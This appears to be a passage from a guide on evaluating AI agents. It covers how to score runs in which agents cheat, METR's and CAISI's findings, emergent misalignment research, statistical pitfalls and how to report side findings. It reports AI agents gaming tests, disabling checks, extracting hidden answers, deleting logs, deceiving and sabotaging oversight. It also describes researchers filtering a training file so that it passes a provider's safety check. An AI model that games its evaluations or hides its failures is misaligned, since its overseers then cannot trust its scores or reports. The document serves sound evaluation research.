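Discarding the runs in which the agent cheated biases the score unless the agent cheats at random. Rogero cites a benchmark in which models that did not reward hack on standard tasks sometimes did so on harder versions. Suppose that half the 100 runs were on easy tasks, where the agent passed 44 of 50 honestly. On the hard tasks it passed 4 honestly and 12 by cheating, and failed 34. It therefore passed 4 of the 38 hard runs in which it didn't cheat, and at that rate it would probably have passed only about one of the other 12 honestly. The score should be about 49%, close to what the team gets by counting the 12 as failures.

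Discarding runs can even raise the score. If 10 of the 40 failures were unsuccessful attempts to cheat and the team discards those too, 48 passes remain out of 78 runs, or 61.5%. This could easily happen, because failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones in most of CAISI's tests.

Counting cheating as failure is simple, and the agent did fail to do the task as intended. It also gives developers no reason to want a model that cheats. But a model may cheat on a task it could have done properly, so this rule can underestimate ability. When the score is meant to show whether a model could do harm, underestimating is more dangerous than overestimating. Counting cheating as success gives an upper limit on the score. It is also right when the "cheat" turns out to be a valid solution that the designers had not foreseen, as when Claude Opus 4.5 solved an airline task through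 a loophole in the policy.

The rule can also change which model scores higher. A second agent that passes 55 of 100 runs, all without cheating, scores lower than the first if cheating counts as success, but seven points higher if cheating counts as failure. According to CAISI's *Background*, counting cheating as success in effect penalizes models that keep to the intent of the instructions.

Models' cheating rates differ enough for this correction to matter. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that the probability of cheating on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports rates from the startup Gray Swan ranging from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both tests were built to measure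 cheating, so rates in an ordinary evaluation may be quite different.

### The 50% time horizon

The choice of rule can matter far more when the result is not a pass rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so the horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the model works.

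To estimate it, METR has a model attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results. METR (2026) gives the formula in a March post on its statistical methods:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half.

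Solving for the horizon gives h = t × (p ÷ (1 − p))^(1/β). The horizon depends on the odds of success, which climb steeply as the pass rate nears 100%. Suppose β is 1 and a model passes 40% of tasks that take an expert 16 hours. Its horizon is about 11 hours. At a pass rate of 80% the horizon is 64 hours, and at 95% it is 304 hours. These figures only illustrate the effect, because METR fits the curve to all the tasks at once and also estimates β.

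### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks before the model's release. It detected cheating more often than for any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In some runs the model used intermediate submissions to find out about hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon three ways:

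| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest. METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* places the lowest value roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A reader could therefore conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was behind the best models or far ahead of them, depending on the rule.

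The spread is so wide because the model cheated on some of the longest tasks, which have the most influence on a strong model's estimated horizon. A strong model passes most short tasks, so they provide little information. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several informative long tasks. It then had to extrapolate from tasks the model mostly passed to a 50% point well beyond them. Many different curves fit such data about equally well, so the interval reached 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Counting the attempts as successes moved the 50% point even further out. METR had already warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

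Each interval is also calculated as if its own rule were correct. The range of 5 to 40 hours accounts for chance in the results, but not for the possibility that the model could have done some of the tasks honestly.

METR based its conclusion on other evidence, namely benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. This is plausible, but an argument from the trend would fail if the model had jumped ahead of it, and METR doesn't say whether anyone had checked OpenAI's scores for cheating. OpenAI also had to approve the post, though METR says it didn't change any conclusions because of that review.

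METR did well to publish all three values. If it had given only the standard one, readers would have treated 11.3 hours as an ordinary measurement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks in November. These should make an estimate depend less on a handful of tasks, if models do not cheat on them too.

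None of the three rules corrects for cheating that nobody detects. In the invented evaluation, if the team had noticed only six of the 12 cheating runs, counting those as failures would have given 54% instead of 48%. METR says it could become more worried about a future model that misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to evade detection. Such a model could also get a higher corrected score without being more capable.

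### What CAISI found in its own evaluations

At the rates of cheating that CAISI found in its older transcripts, the choice of rule usually matters much less. Hamin and Edelman, who present the review, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how it is implemented, in a way that subverts the measurement. CAISI's reviewer models may have missed some cases, so these shares are lower bounds:

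| Test | What the agents did | Share of runs that passed this way |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Looked up solutions online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Looked up a newer, already repaired version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Crashed the target without using the flaw the task specified | 4.8% |

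The gap between the highest and lowest corrected scores equals the share of runs that passed by cheating. On Cybench the gap is 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty from chance, so any correction rule will do. A team can calculate this gap before debating which rule to use.

An average over several models can understate the effect on one of them. For example, the whole 0.2% in the third row comes from o4-mini, where it amounts to 1% of runs. Correcting for it would lower o4-mini's score by a point and leave GPT-5's unchanged.

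These shares also can't be compared with Cursor's figure of 63% for Claude Opus 4.8, which is a share of successful runs only. If agents passed 20% of their CVE-Bench runs, the 4.8% would amount to 24% of the passes.

CAISI suggests that evaluators find and discard the affected runs when rule-breaking is rare. When it is common, the scorer can include a reviewer model that automatically marks those runs as failures. This saves work, but if evaluators applied the advice to each model separately, they would discard runs for a model that cheats rarely and count failures against one that cheats often, so the two scores would not be comparable. Evaluators should choose one rule for all the models in a comparison before seeing how it affects the scores.

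### Repairing the tasks and running them again

Rerunning a task measures how well a model does without cheating, so evaluators don't have to guess. On CVE-Bench, several models found ways around the same few tasks, which suggests those tasks needed repair. CAISI also changed its prompts and settings. Its coding tests now run offline, and its hacking tests let agents install software and connect only to approved addresses. These limits can also block legitimate work, so a test may underestimate what an agent could do with ordinary internet access.

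Some of CAISI's own rules had been unclear. Its CVE-Bench prompt forbade agents to look up any additional information about the specified flaw, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download and inspect the program's source code. The new prompt allows this, and adds that an agent will fail if it produces the required effect without using that flaw.

Suppose the 12 cheating runs in the invented evaluation all came from four tasks with five runs each. Of the other eight runs on those tasks, two were honest passes and six were failures. The team closes the loophole and reruns all 20, and the agent passes five. Adding these to the 46 honest passes from the other 80 runs gives a corrected score of 51%.

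The team should rerun all 20 because rerunning only the 12 would tend to raise the score. If the agent cheats mainly when it is stuck, the team would be replacing the agent's least promising runs with new attempts while keeping its honest successes.

After Scale AI caught models looking up the answers to test questions online, it blocked Hugging Face, where many of the tests were hosted, and by CAISI's account the models' performance fell by about 15%. Somebody still has to check the new runs for cheating because, as Rogero notes, agents often look for another way to cheat when one is closed.

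Repairing a test changes it slightly. When METR (2026) revised its time horizon suite in January, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. It now publishes results from the old and new suites as separate series. A team that wants to compare older and newer models on the same test has to run the older models on the repaired tasks too, which may be impossible if developers have withdrawn those models.

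If the team can't repair the tasks and the rules produce very different scores, it can withdraw the score. Withdrawing it requires no assumption about the model, but readers will then look for another number, perhaps one that nobody has checked. Publishing the range, as METR did, is usually more useful. Withdrawal makes more sense if the transcripts are missing, since the team then can't tell how many runs to correct.

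### Letting readers recompute the score, and reviewing old ones

A reader needs four counts for each task: honest passes, passes by cheating, failed attempts to cheat, and other failures. In the invented evaluation, the totals would be 48, 12, 10 and 30, which are enough to calculate the 61.5% and every score in the table. The reader also needs the evaluator's definition of cheating, the rule used to calculate the published score, any task weights, and the version of each task. For a time horizon, the reader also needs the human completion times and the analysis code. METR publishes its code and raw data.

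Older scores need review when an evaluator finds a loophole that was already open when earlier models were tested. Users of SWE-bench Verified discovered that agents could find information about later versions of the code in the git history. CAISI points out that others could assess how much this loophole had affected the results because the test's public repository holds transcripts of leaderboard submissions. Scores also need review when a better detection method becomes available, as with Anthropic's correction of its BrowseComp score, or when someone finds an error in the analysis, such as the curve-fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026.

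If evaluators review only the newest models and count their cheating as failure, progress will look slower than it was, because any cheating by earlier models still counts as success. Evaluators can't assume that older models were too weak to cheat, since CAISI found that even GPT-4o bypassed the intended vulnerability on CVE-Bench.

Few teams have time to review every old score, so they should start with those that people still use and that a different scoring rule could move across a threshold. If a developer adds safeguards once a model passes 50% of a test, the agent in the invented evaluation would need them with a score of 54.5% or 60%, but not with 48%. With a threshold of 30%, all three rules lead to the same decision, so the review can wait.

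## Turning a side finding into a main result

A finding near the top of the ranking may deserve a study of its own, with the behaviour as the new target property. The runs in which a team first noticed the behaviour are exploratory and can't confirm the hypothesis they suggested. Confirmatory work tests the hypothesis on data that did not suggest it. In 2015 physicists at CERN saw signs of a new particle, but the signs disappeared when they collected more data. By contrast, when a language model gave an odd answer about human values in late 2024, further tests strengthened the finding.

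### Why the data that suggested a hypothesis cannot confirm it

Suppose an evaluator compares two models on 40 behaviours that the test was not designed to measure. She counts a difference as real if chance alone would produce one that large only 1% of the time. If the models don't actually differ on any of the 40, and the comparisons are independent, her chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − a)^m

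where a is the chance of a false alarm in a single comparison and m is the number of comparisons. With a = 0.01 and m = 40, the result is 33%. At the looser threshold of 5%, which many sciences use, it is 87%.

Suppose the newer model seems to apologise more often. The evaluator can't test this on the same runs, because she picked apologies out of 40 behaviours for looking unusual in those runs. In a new set of runs she makes only one comparison, so her chance of another false alarm is back to 1%.

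She could instead use a stricter threshold from the start. Dividing 5% by 40 gives 0.125%, and at that threshold the chance of any false alarm stays below 5% even if the comparisons are not independent. But she would also miss more real differences, and she has to know how many comparisons she is making. Someone who reads transcripts looking for anything odd has no list of comparisons to count, so no formula can correct for them, and only fresh data can test what that person finds.

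The number of comparisons can also grow without anyone noticing. The evaluator may have to decide whether a half-apology counts, whether to include runs that crashed, whether to use all the tasks or only the hard ones, and whether to pool two versions of the prompt. Four yes-or-no choices allow 16 analyses. She may run only one, but if she chooses it after looking at the data, she will tend to pick one that favours the pattern she has seen. Statisticians call this the problem of forking paths. Here the true chance of a false alarm is between 1% and 16%, depending on how much the analyses overlap.

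The problem gets worse if she writes her report as though she had predicted the result. A reader who thinks she tested one hypothesis will put the chance of a false alarm at 1%, when it was 33%. She can make this mistake honestly, because an explanation she thought of after seeing the result can soon feel like something she expected all along.

Even when a behaviour is real, the first estimate of its rate is usually too high. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 5% of runs, and each reader checks 20 runs and reports it only if it appears at least three times. About 92% of readers would report nothing. The rest would report an average rate of 16%, more than three times the true rate. A lower rate in a follow-up study therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the original finding, and a team that plans its follow-up around the first estimate will probably collect too few runs.

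### The bump at 750 GeV

ATLAS and CMS are two detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, each run by its own team. Both teams search for pairs of photons whose combined mass clusters around one value, as a new particle decaying into two photons would cause. In December 2015, both reported an excess of pairs near 750 GeV (a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass), about six times the mass of the Higgs boson. Although the teams were looking for such excesses, nobody had predicted one at 750 GeV, so the result raised the same statistical problem as a side finding.

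Physicists express the size of an excess in standard deviations, or sigma, above what known processes would produce. Local significance is based on the chance of an excess that large at one particular mass and width, while global significance is based on the chance of one anywhere in the range searched. *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2016) describes one search covering masses from 200 to 2,000 GeV and widths of up to 10% of the mass. The largest excess had a local significance of 3.9 sigma and a global significance of 2.1 sigma.

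As probabilities, 3.9 sigma is about 1 in 21,000 and 2.1 sigma is about 1 in 56. By the formula above, searching all those masses and widths was equivalent to making about 370 independent comparisons. Physicists require 5 sigma for a discovery, or 1 in 3.5 million according to Scientific American's *Hope for a New Particle Fizzles at the LHC*.

The CMS evidence was weaker. *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* (2016) gives a local significance of 3.4 sigma and a global significance of 1.6 sigma for CMS's new and older data combined. *LHC 750 GeV Diphoton excess in a radiative seesaw model* (2015) puts the global significance below 1 sigma for the new data alone.

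Some theorists thought the agreement between the detectors made up for this. *First interpretation of the 750 GeV di-photon resonance at the LHC* (2015) argued that one team's bump could determine where to look in the other team's data, so that data would need no correction for searching elsewhere. By this reasoning, the total significance exceeded 3 sigma and was "strong evidence for new physics".

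The argument would be sound if the first team's result had fixed exactly what to look for in the second team's data. But ATLAS's data best fitted a wide bump, about 45 GeV across, and CMS's best fitted a narrow one. Physicists had seen both results before they decided that the bumps were the same.

The global significance also covers only one search, and the teams run many. If they ran, say, 100 independent searches and no new particles existed, there would be about an 84% chance of at least one reaching a global significance of 2.1 sigma. ATLAS had already seen an excess of 2.5 sigma globally near 2,000 GeV in a search for pairs of other particles, but related searches of similar sensitivity did not find it. *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* calls a "truly global significance" hard or impossible to estimate thoroughly.

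The size of the excess also depended on an analysis choice. To measure a bump, physicists must first estimate the smooth curve that known processes would produce. In *The Significance of the 750 GeV Fluctuation*, Davis, Fairbairn and colleagues (2016) replaced ATLAS's curve with a more flexible one, and the local significance fell from 3.9 to 2 sigma. They argued that ATLAS's curve fitted the plentiful data at low energies but not the data around the bump. They may have been right, but they also chose their curve after seeing the data, so their result could not settle the question either.

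Theorists wrote some 500 papers about what the particle might be. By August 2016, the teams had collected nearly four times as much new data as in 2015. If the particle had been real, the significance should have grown roughly with the square root of the amount of data, from 3.9 sigma to about 8.5 with both years combined. Even a signal only 60% as strong as the 2015 data suggested would have reached about 5 sigma.

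Instead, the significance fell to about 2 sigma, and CMS saw no significant excess. *And so to bed for the 750 GeV bump* (Commissariat, 2016) quotes ATLAS's conclusion that the 2015 excess was a statistical fluctuation. Tommaso Dorigo, a member of the CMS team, told Commissariat that theorists "should have known better". But he also said the bump had looked similar to an early sign of the Higgs boson in 2011, which turned out to be real. Nobody could have told the two apart by studying the first data more closely.

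Dorigo was doubtful mainly because physicists have seen many fluctuations disappear, while the existing theory has held up extremely well. Suppose that before a search like this, a physicist puts the chance of a new particle at 1 in 1,000, and the data are 100 times as likely if the particle exists as if it doesn't. The physicist should then put the chance that it exists at only about 9%. Evaluators seldom have a theory this reliable for judging how surprising a result is.

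### An odd answer about human values

In the autumn of 2024, Jan Betley and his colleagues had just submitted a paper on whether language models can describe behaviours they learned in training. They decided to strengthen it with more experiments and went back to a list of failed ones. In one, they had wanted to train OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, meaning code with flaws an attacker could exploit, and then test whether it could report doing so. The experiment had failed because OpenAI's automatic check rejected the training file.

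Betley says the experiment was low priority, and he spent the first month on other things. When he came back to it, he removed examples that looked suspicious, such as those with a variable called `evil_payload`, but the check still rejected the file. He then had GPT-4o rate how suspicious each remaining example would look to a layman, and searched for the cut-off that kept the most examples while getting the file accepted.

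While trying out the trained model, he asked it how aligned it was with human values. The experiment was about the code, and he later could not say why he had asked. The model rated itself much lower than the original GPT-4o rated itself. He told his colleague Anna Sztyber-Betley, who suggested asking it for a napalm recipe, but the model refused. They then asked for its three thoughts about humans and AIs, and after some attempts it gave a clearly misaligned answer.

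They could easily have missed the effect. The final wording of that question draws a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time, so ten attempts with it would probably have turned up nothing. Betley does not remember the wording he used at first. The effect was also very weak with 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, so they would probably have missed it if OpenAI's check had been somewhat stricter. They could also have taken the model's refusal to give a napalm recipe as proof that it was fine.

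Betley's persistence with the training file mattered, as did his decision to pursue an answer that confused him. But he thinks the team was very lucky, and that other researchers may have come close to interesting findings and missed them.

### Ruling out the dull explanations

Owain Evans, who supervised the work, was sceptical at first. He told the podcast host Filan that the training might have broken the model, so that it gave random answers, some of them nasty. The team tested this and other explanations by training comparison models, each differing from the insecure-code model in one main respect.

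| Comparison model | Explanation it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with no extra training | The model always gave some answers like this | No misaligned answers |
| Trained on nearly the same requests, with secure code | Any narrow training on code has this effect | Almost none, perhaps 1% or 2% |
| Trained on insecure code that the user had asked for, for example for a class | Insecure code has this effect whatever the context | Misalignment mostly disappeared |
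| Trained to comply with harmful requests | The training merely removed the model's safeguards | Very few misaligned answers |

The third comparison is the most informative, because the answers contain the same flawed code and only the request differs. It suggests that the model learned something from the apparent intent behind the code. The fourth explains the napalm refusal. The insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests, but it volunteered malicious advice to people whose requests were harmless.

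For their main measurement in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) asked eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored each answer for harm from 0 to 100, and the team discarded incoherent answers. The narrowly trained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model.

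The team had chosen these eight questions partly because they brought out the behaviour. According to Filan, the rate was about 6% on a larger set of questions that the team had fixed in advance. New samples of the eight questions would presumably give about 20% again, so the difference isn't just luck. The 6% is the better estimate of how often the model misbehaves on questions of this general kind. Neither figure applies to ordinary use, where people ask about other things.

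Another of the team's tests, which measured deception, worked less well. The comparison models trained on code also scored fairly high on it. Evans thinks the test was too sensitive because its instructions suggested that lying might be acceptable. The insecure-code model still scored highest, but without the comparison models, the team might have attributed its whole score to emergent misalignment.

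*Emergent Misalignment*, a set of conference slides by Betley, Tan and colleagues, reports that the misalignment increased with the size of the dataset, but not when the same data was repeated several times. This supports the view that the examples caused the misalignment. The team could not produce the effect by putting examples in the prompt instead of training on them.

Before releasing the result, the team described the experiment to other researchers and asked them to predict the outcome, without telling them it was surprising. The researchers did not expect what the team had found. Evans calls this a little survey, so it can't show exactly how surprising the result was. But the survey took little effort, and the team could only do it before publication, because afterwards many people would have mistakenly remembered expecting the result.

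### What other researchers found

The team released its paper in February 2025. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using a stricter scorer and 44 questions from the original work. They also trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct advice did not.

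All of this training used examples written by a model that had been told to be wrong, so the trained model might have been copying some hidden quality of the text. Wang and colleagues therefore tried reinforcement learning on another model, o3-mini. They gave it higher scores for wrong answers and no examples to copy, and it still became misaligned.

The researchers also found a pattern of activity inside the models that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. These experiments are stronger evidence that the pattern affects the behaviour than a correlation would be.

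Some of their tests produced no broad misalignment. A model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Training on human-written mistakes, as opposed to synthetic ones, caused broad misalignment only when the trained model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

Anthropic got a different result on cheating. In *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans told Qureshi that Anthropic had trained a Claude model to code using close to its usual method, with some tasks that the model could cheat on. As the model learned to cheat, it developed many kinds of bad behaviour unrelated to code. The two companies used different models and tasks, and nobody has established which difference matters.

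Results also vary between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and found more misalignment on all six tests, with the largest increase, 23 percentage points, on deception. It then trained a range of open models twice each, with different random starting points, and called an effect consistent only if it was significant both times. Some models showed a significant effect only once. Larger models were more susceptible, and so were models that started out better aligned, perhaps partly because their alignment had more room to decline.

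*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compared models trained on different datasets. Those trained on bad medical, sports or financial advice closely resembled one another but generally differed from those trained on insecure code. "Emergent misalignment" may therefore refer to several related effects.

The team's paper appeared in Nature in January 2026, 11 months after the first release. It reports a rate of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. It also shows the effect after training on number sequences such as 666 and 911, though mainly when the questions had the same format as the training data. The effect also appeared in base models, which haven't been trained to act as assistants, so the usual safety training can't be the sole cause.

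Betley and colleagues say that their tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice, and that the cause of the effect is still an open question. The replications are better evidence than acceptance by a journal, because reviewers usually assess a paper without repeating its experiments.

### Four criteria for a main result

A side finding is ready to become a main result when it holds on new data, persists under the obvious controls, appears in more than one setup, and changes what other people should believe or do. The table applies these criteria to both cases as they stood when the researchers first made them public.

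| Criterion | 750 GeV excess, December 2015 | Emergent misalignment, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Holds on fresh data | Not yet tested | Yes, though at 6% instead of 20% on the questions fixed in advance |
| Survives the obvious controls | Doubtful, because it depended on the background curve | Yes, against four comparison models |
| Extends beyond one setup | Partly, since both detectors saw an excess but of different widths | Partly, since other models showed it less clearly than GPT-4o |
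| Changes what others should believe or do | Yes, if real | Yes, because companies often train models on narrow tasks |

The excess had not reappeared in new data by August 2016. Other groups had found emergent misalignment with many more models and datasets by January 2026.

In December 2015 the excess did best on the fourth criterion, importance, which was the only one physicists could judge without more data. A new particle would have changed physics, which was a good reason to check the excess quickly but not evidence that it was real. Teams should therefore use importance to decide how much work a finding deserves, and the other three criteria to decide what they can claim about it.

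Fresh data should be a requirement, but the third criterion can be more flexible. For example, a behaviour that appears in only one model can still be a main result if millions of people use that model and the team limits its claim to it.

A side finding can meet all four criteria even if its cause is unknown. Researchers still disagree about why emergent misalignment happens, but a company that trains models on narrow tasks already has reason to test them more broadly afterwards.

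ATLAS and CMS handled the excess well. They published the local and global significance, did not claim a discovery and kept collecting data. The theorists had less reason to hurry, since new collider data would settle the question within months. An evaluation team that expects a new model or a larger set of runs soon can often wait for those results.

### A new study or a paragraph

Most findings that pass the quick checks need only a paragraph in the existing report. A paragraph is enough when the behaviour affects only one test, when a simple count answers the question, or when no decision depends on knowing more. Anthropic's short passage about the planted pizza sentence was a reasonable length, though a count of such replies would have improved it.

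A new study makes sense when the finding could change a decision and the existing evaluation can't test it. Betley's team originally asked models about their own code. To learn whether the models were misaligned more broadly, the team needed other questions and several newly trained models, which would not have fitted into a paper about self-knowledge. According to Filan, the team did speculate in a footnote to the earlier paper that the insecure-code models gave odd answers about themselves because they were more likely to lie.

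Whether to turn a side finding into a main result can also depend on how many runs it would take. Suppose Marin, who is following up the deleted `build.log`, wants to know whether the agent deletes logs more often when they record failures. If the rates are around 5% and 2.5%, she needs about 900 runs of each kind, as calculated earlier. Doing that many runs may be worthwhile for an agent about to take charge of a company's records. For a model that its developer will soon withdraw, a paragraph giving the count and the number of transcripts examined is enough.

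Some fresh data may already exist. Osei had read 23 of the 500 runs when she began to suspect the agent of hiding its failures, so the other 477 did not influence her suspicion. Marin can use them as a first test if she writes down what counts as hiding before anyone searches them. A team can also plan for this from the start by reading half of its runs for ideas and leaving the other half unread, but readers then have fewer runs in which to notice rare behaviour. The reserved runs also share any fault in the setup, so testing on them guards against chance findings but not against artefacts.

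### The case for preregistration

Preregistration means publishing or depositing a dated plan before collecting the data. The plan includes the hypothesis, the number of runs, the counting rule and the analysis. Marin might commit to 900 runs in which the log records failed tests and 900 in which it records passed ones. She would count a deletion if the agent removed or emptied the file and did not restore it. She would compare the two deletion rates once, at the 5% level, and report the result whatever it is.

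Defenders argue that such a plan shows readers which results are confirmatory. Marin can still try other analyses, but she can't pass them off as the one she planned. The plan also helps her avoid fooling herself, because she can check what she predicted. Writing it takes perhaps an hour, which is very little compared with 1,800 runs.

The 20% rate came from questions chosen partly for their results. Betley's team also fixed other questions in advance, which lets readers judge how much that choice raised the rate.

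### The case against it

One objection to preregistration is that it makes exploratory work look second-rate. Nobody could have preregistered the discovery of emergent misalignment, since it began with a question that Betley had no particular reason to ask. If reviewers and funders trust only planned results, researchers will spend less time looking for unplanned ones, or will pretend they planned them.

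*Exploratory Experiments* (Franklin, 2005) gives a good defence of exploration, though it is not about preregistration. In the 1980s, biologists studying how yeast cells divide measured the activity of one or two genes at a time, so they chose each gene because a theory pointed to it. In two decades they found about 100 genes whose activity rises and falls as the cell divides. In 1998, Spellman and colleagues used DNA microarrays, which measure nearly all of a cell's genes at once. They had no hypothesis about any particular gene, and they identified about 800 such genes from about 400,000 measurements.

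Franklin concludes that exploration becomes efficient when an instrument measures many things at once. Transcripts similarly capture far more than the score. But Franklin adds that the biologists relied on background theory to decide what sort of thing to measure. Exploration without such a guide resembles the occasional crazy experiment that the physicist George Darwin is said to have suggested, such as blowing a trumpet at the tulips every morning.

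A long list of candidates can be useful even if some are wrong. Suppose a survey tests 6,000 genes and lists 800 as rhythmic, and each gene with no real rhythm has a 1% chance of being listed. At most about 60 of the 800 would then be false alarms. A biologist can start work from such a list, but should test any particular gene again before building a theory on it.

Another objection is that preregistration adds little where theory is good. If a theory predicts that a particle has a particular mass, anyone can see what would count against it, so it hardly matters when the plan was written. Registering a vague hypothesis doesn't make it more precise. On this view, researchers who want more reliable results should work on theories that make sharp predictions.

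This objection is persuasive for particle physics, but research on language models has few theories of that kind, and Evans knows of none that predicted emergent misalignment. A dated plan constrains more when theory leaves the evaluator free to choose the questions, the scorer and the cut-off. The objection does show that the plan needs a definite prediction, such as Marin's comparison of two rates, which could easily prove wrong. A prediction that "the agent will sometimes behave deceptively" would be nearly impossible to refute.

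Preregistration also doesn't protect against artefacts. Even if the OPERA team had preregistered every detail of its repeat measurement with short pulses, the loose cable would still have made the neutrinos seem early.

The two sides are mostly talking about different stages of the work. An evaluator reading transcripts for the first time has nothing to register and can follow whatever looks odd. Once the team has a definite claim and is about to pay for new runs, it is worth spending an hour on a plan. If the plan has a mistake, the team can change it and say when and why. A small team without a public registry can email the plan to somebody outside the project, which gives it a date the team cannot alter.

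## Reporting side findings

Most people who hear of a side finding will read only one paragraph about it, perhaps with a transcript excerpt. They can't see the team's log or the ordinary runs that came before the odd one, so the team has to explain in that paragraph that it wasn't looking for the behaviour, how someone noticed the behaviour, how many runs the team examined, how often the behaviour occurred, which explanations the team has ruled out, and what result would change its mind.

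### Two accounts of the same deletion

Suppose L. Marin has finished her comparison of the agent that deleted `build.log`, and her team wants to publish the result. (The numbers are again invented.) A vivid account might read:

> After failing three tests in a row, the agent deleted the log that recorded its failures. It then finished the job without reporting any of this.

Every word of this is true of that run. But a reader will probably conclude that the agent hides its failures and makes a habit of it. A fuller account leaves a different impression:

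> The evaluators were testing software repair and had no plan to study log files. One of them noticed a deletion while reading 23 randomly chosen runs. They then searched all 500 runs, read every match, and found nine in which the agent deleted a log (1.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 3.4%). The task's own scripts do not delete the file. In a new experiment with a plan written in advance, the agent deleted the log in 22 of 900 runs when the log contained failed tests and in 19 of 900 when it contained passed ones. The agent is probably clearing old output. The evaluators would reconsider this explanation if the agent deleted logs of failed tests more often in another scaffold, or denied the deletion when asked. They have not tested other models.

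The fuller account is longer and less striking, but it should change what readers believe. The two deletion rates, 2.4% and 2.1%, give little support to the idea that the agent was hiding anything. They don't rule it out either, since the true value of the first rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 percentage point below the second to 1.7 points above it.

A transcript shows that a behavior can happen, but not how often. A team could collect ten striking transcripts from about 100 runs of an agent that deletes logs in 10% of its runs, or from about 100,000 runs of an agent that does so in 0.01%. The printed examples would look the same, although the first agent deletes logs a thousand times as often.

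Axios covered ROME, an agent built by an Alibaba-affiliated team, under a headline saying that it "freed itself and started secretly mining crypto". The article ended by saying that agents going beyond their prompts "are no longer rare", but it supported this claim about frequency with only a handful of separate incidents. *Let It Flow*, the paper on ROME, gives no rate for the mining. Its abstract says that the team trained ROME on more than a million trajectories, or records of an agent's attempts at tasks. In a pool of that size, the paper is compatible with ten episodes of mining, a rate of 0.001%, or ten thousand, a rate of 1%.

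### Which runs to count, and what else to state

A denominator can also mislead if it includes runs in which the behaviour could hardly have occurred. Anthropic looked for training episodes in which Claude Mythos 5 excused a reckless or dishonest act on the grounds that a website or application was only simulated. It found this in about 0.025% of all training episodes. The cases were concentrated in certain interactive computer and website tasks, where the rate was 0.65% early in training and 0.14% late. The overall rate is useful for judging how much of the training was affected, but someone about to let the model operate a web browser needs the rates for similar tasks, which are up to 26 times higher. Anthropic was right to report both the overall and task-specific rates, and to add that the websites in these tasks were in fact simulated.

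A report of zero occurrences should also state the number of runs. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face and found that none of its eight production models attacked. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained to reward hack attacked in 38% of runs. This makes the zeros more informative, because it shows that the attack was possible in the simulation. The 38% has an uncertainty range of roughly 26% to 52%, which is about what 50 runs would produce. If the other models also had 50 runs each, a zero would rule out only rates above about 6%.

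Readers also need to know which version of the model the team tested and what protections surrounded it. In July Anthropic explained that the models in its incidents had kept their safety training but had run without the classifiers and monitoring used in its released products. Readers who didn't know those protections were missing would overestimate the danger to ordinary users, and some might dismiss the result if they assumed the company had also removed the safety training.

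If a reviewer model did the counting, the report should state how well it agreed with people. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, writes that Anthropic similarly advises other developers to check AI graders against human experts, report statistical uncertainty, and document the test configuration so that others can reproduce the results.

Teams seldom state what evidence would change their minds, although doing so takes only one sentence. Anthropic's July account of its incidents could have said that the company would drop its explanation if the model kept attacking after seeing better evidence that the internet was real. Readers would then have known what to look for in the September replays. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes closer. It lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than Anthropic believes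 and that capabilities or tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, so readers know which conclusions to doubt if either is true.

### Where side findings have appeared

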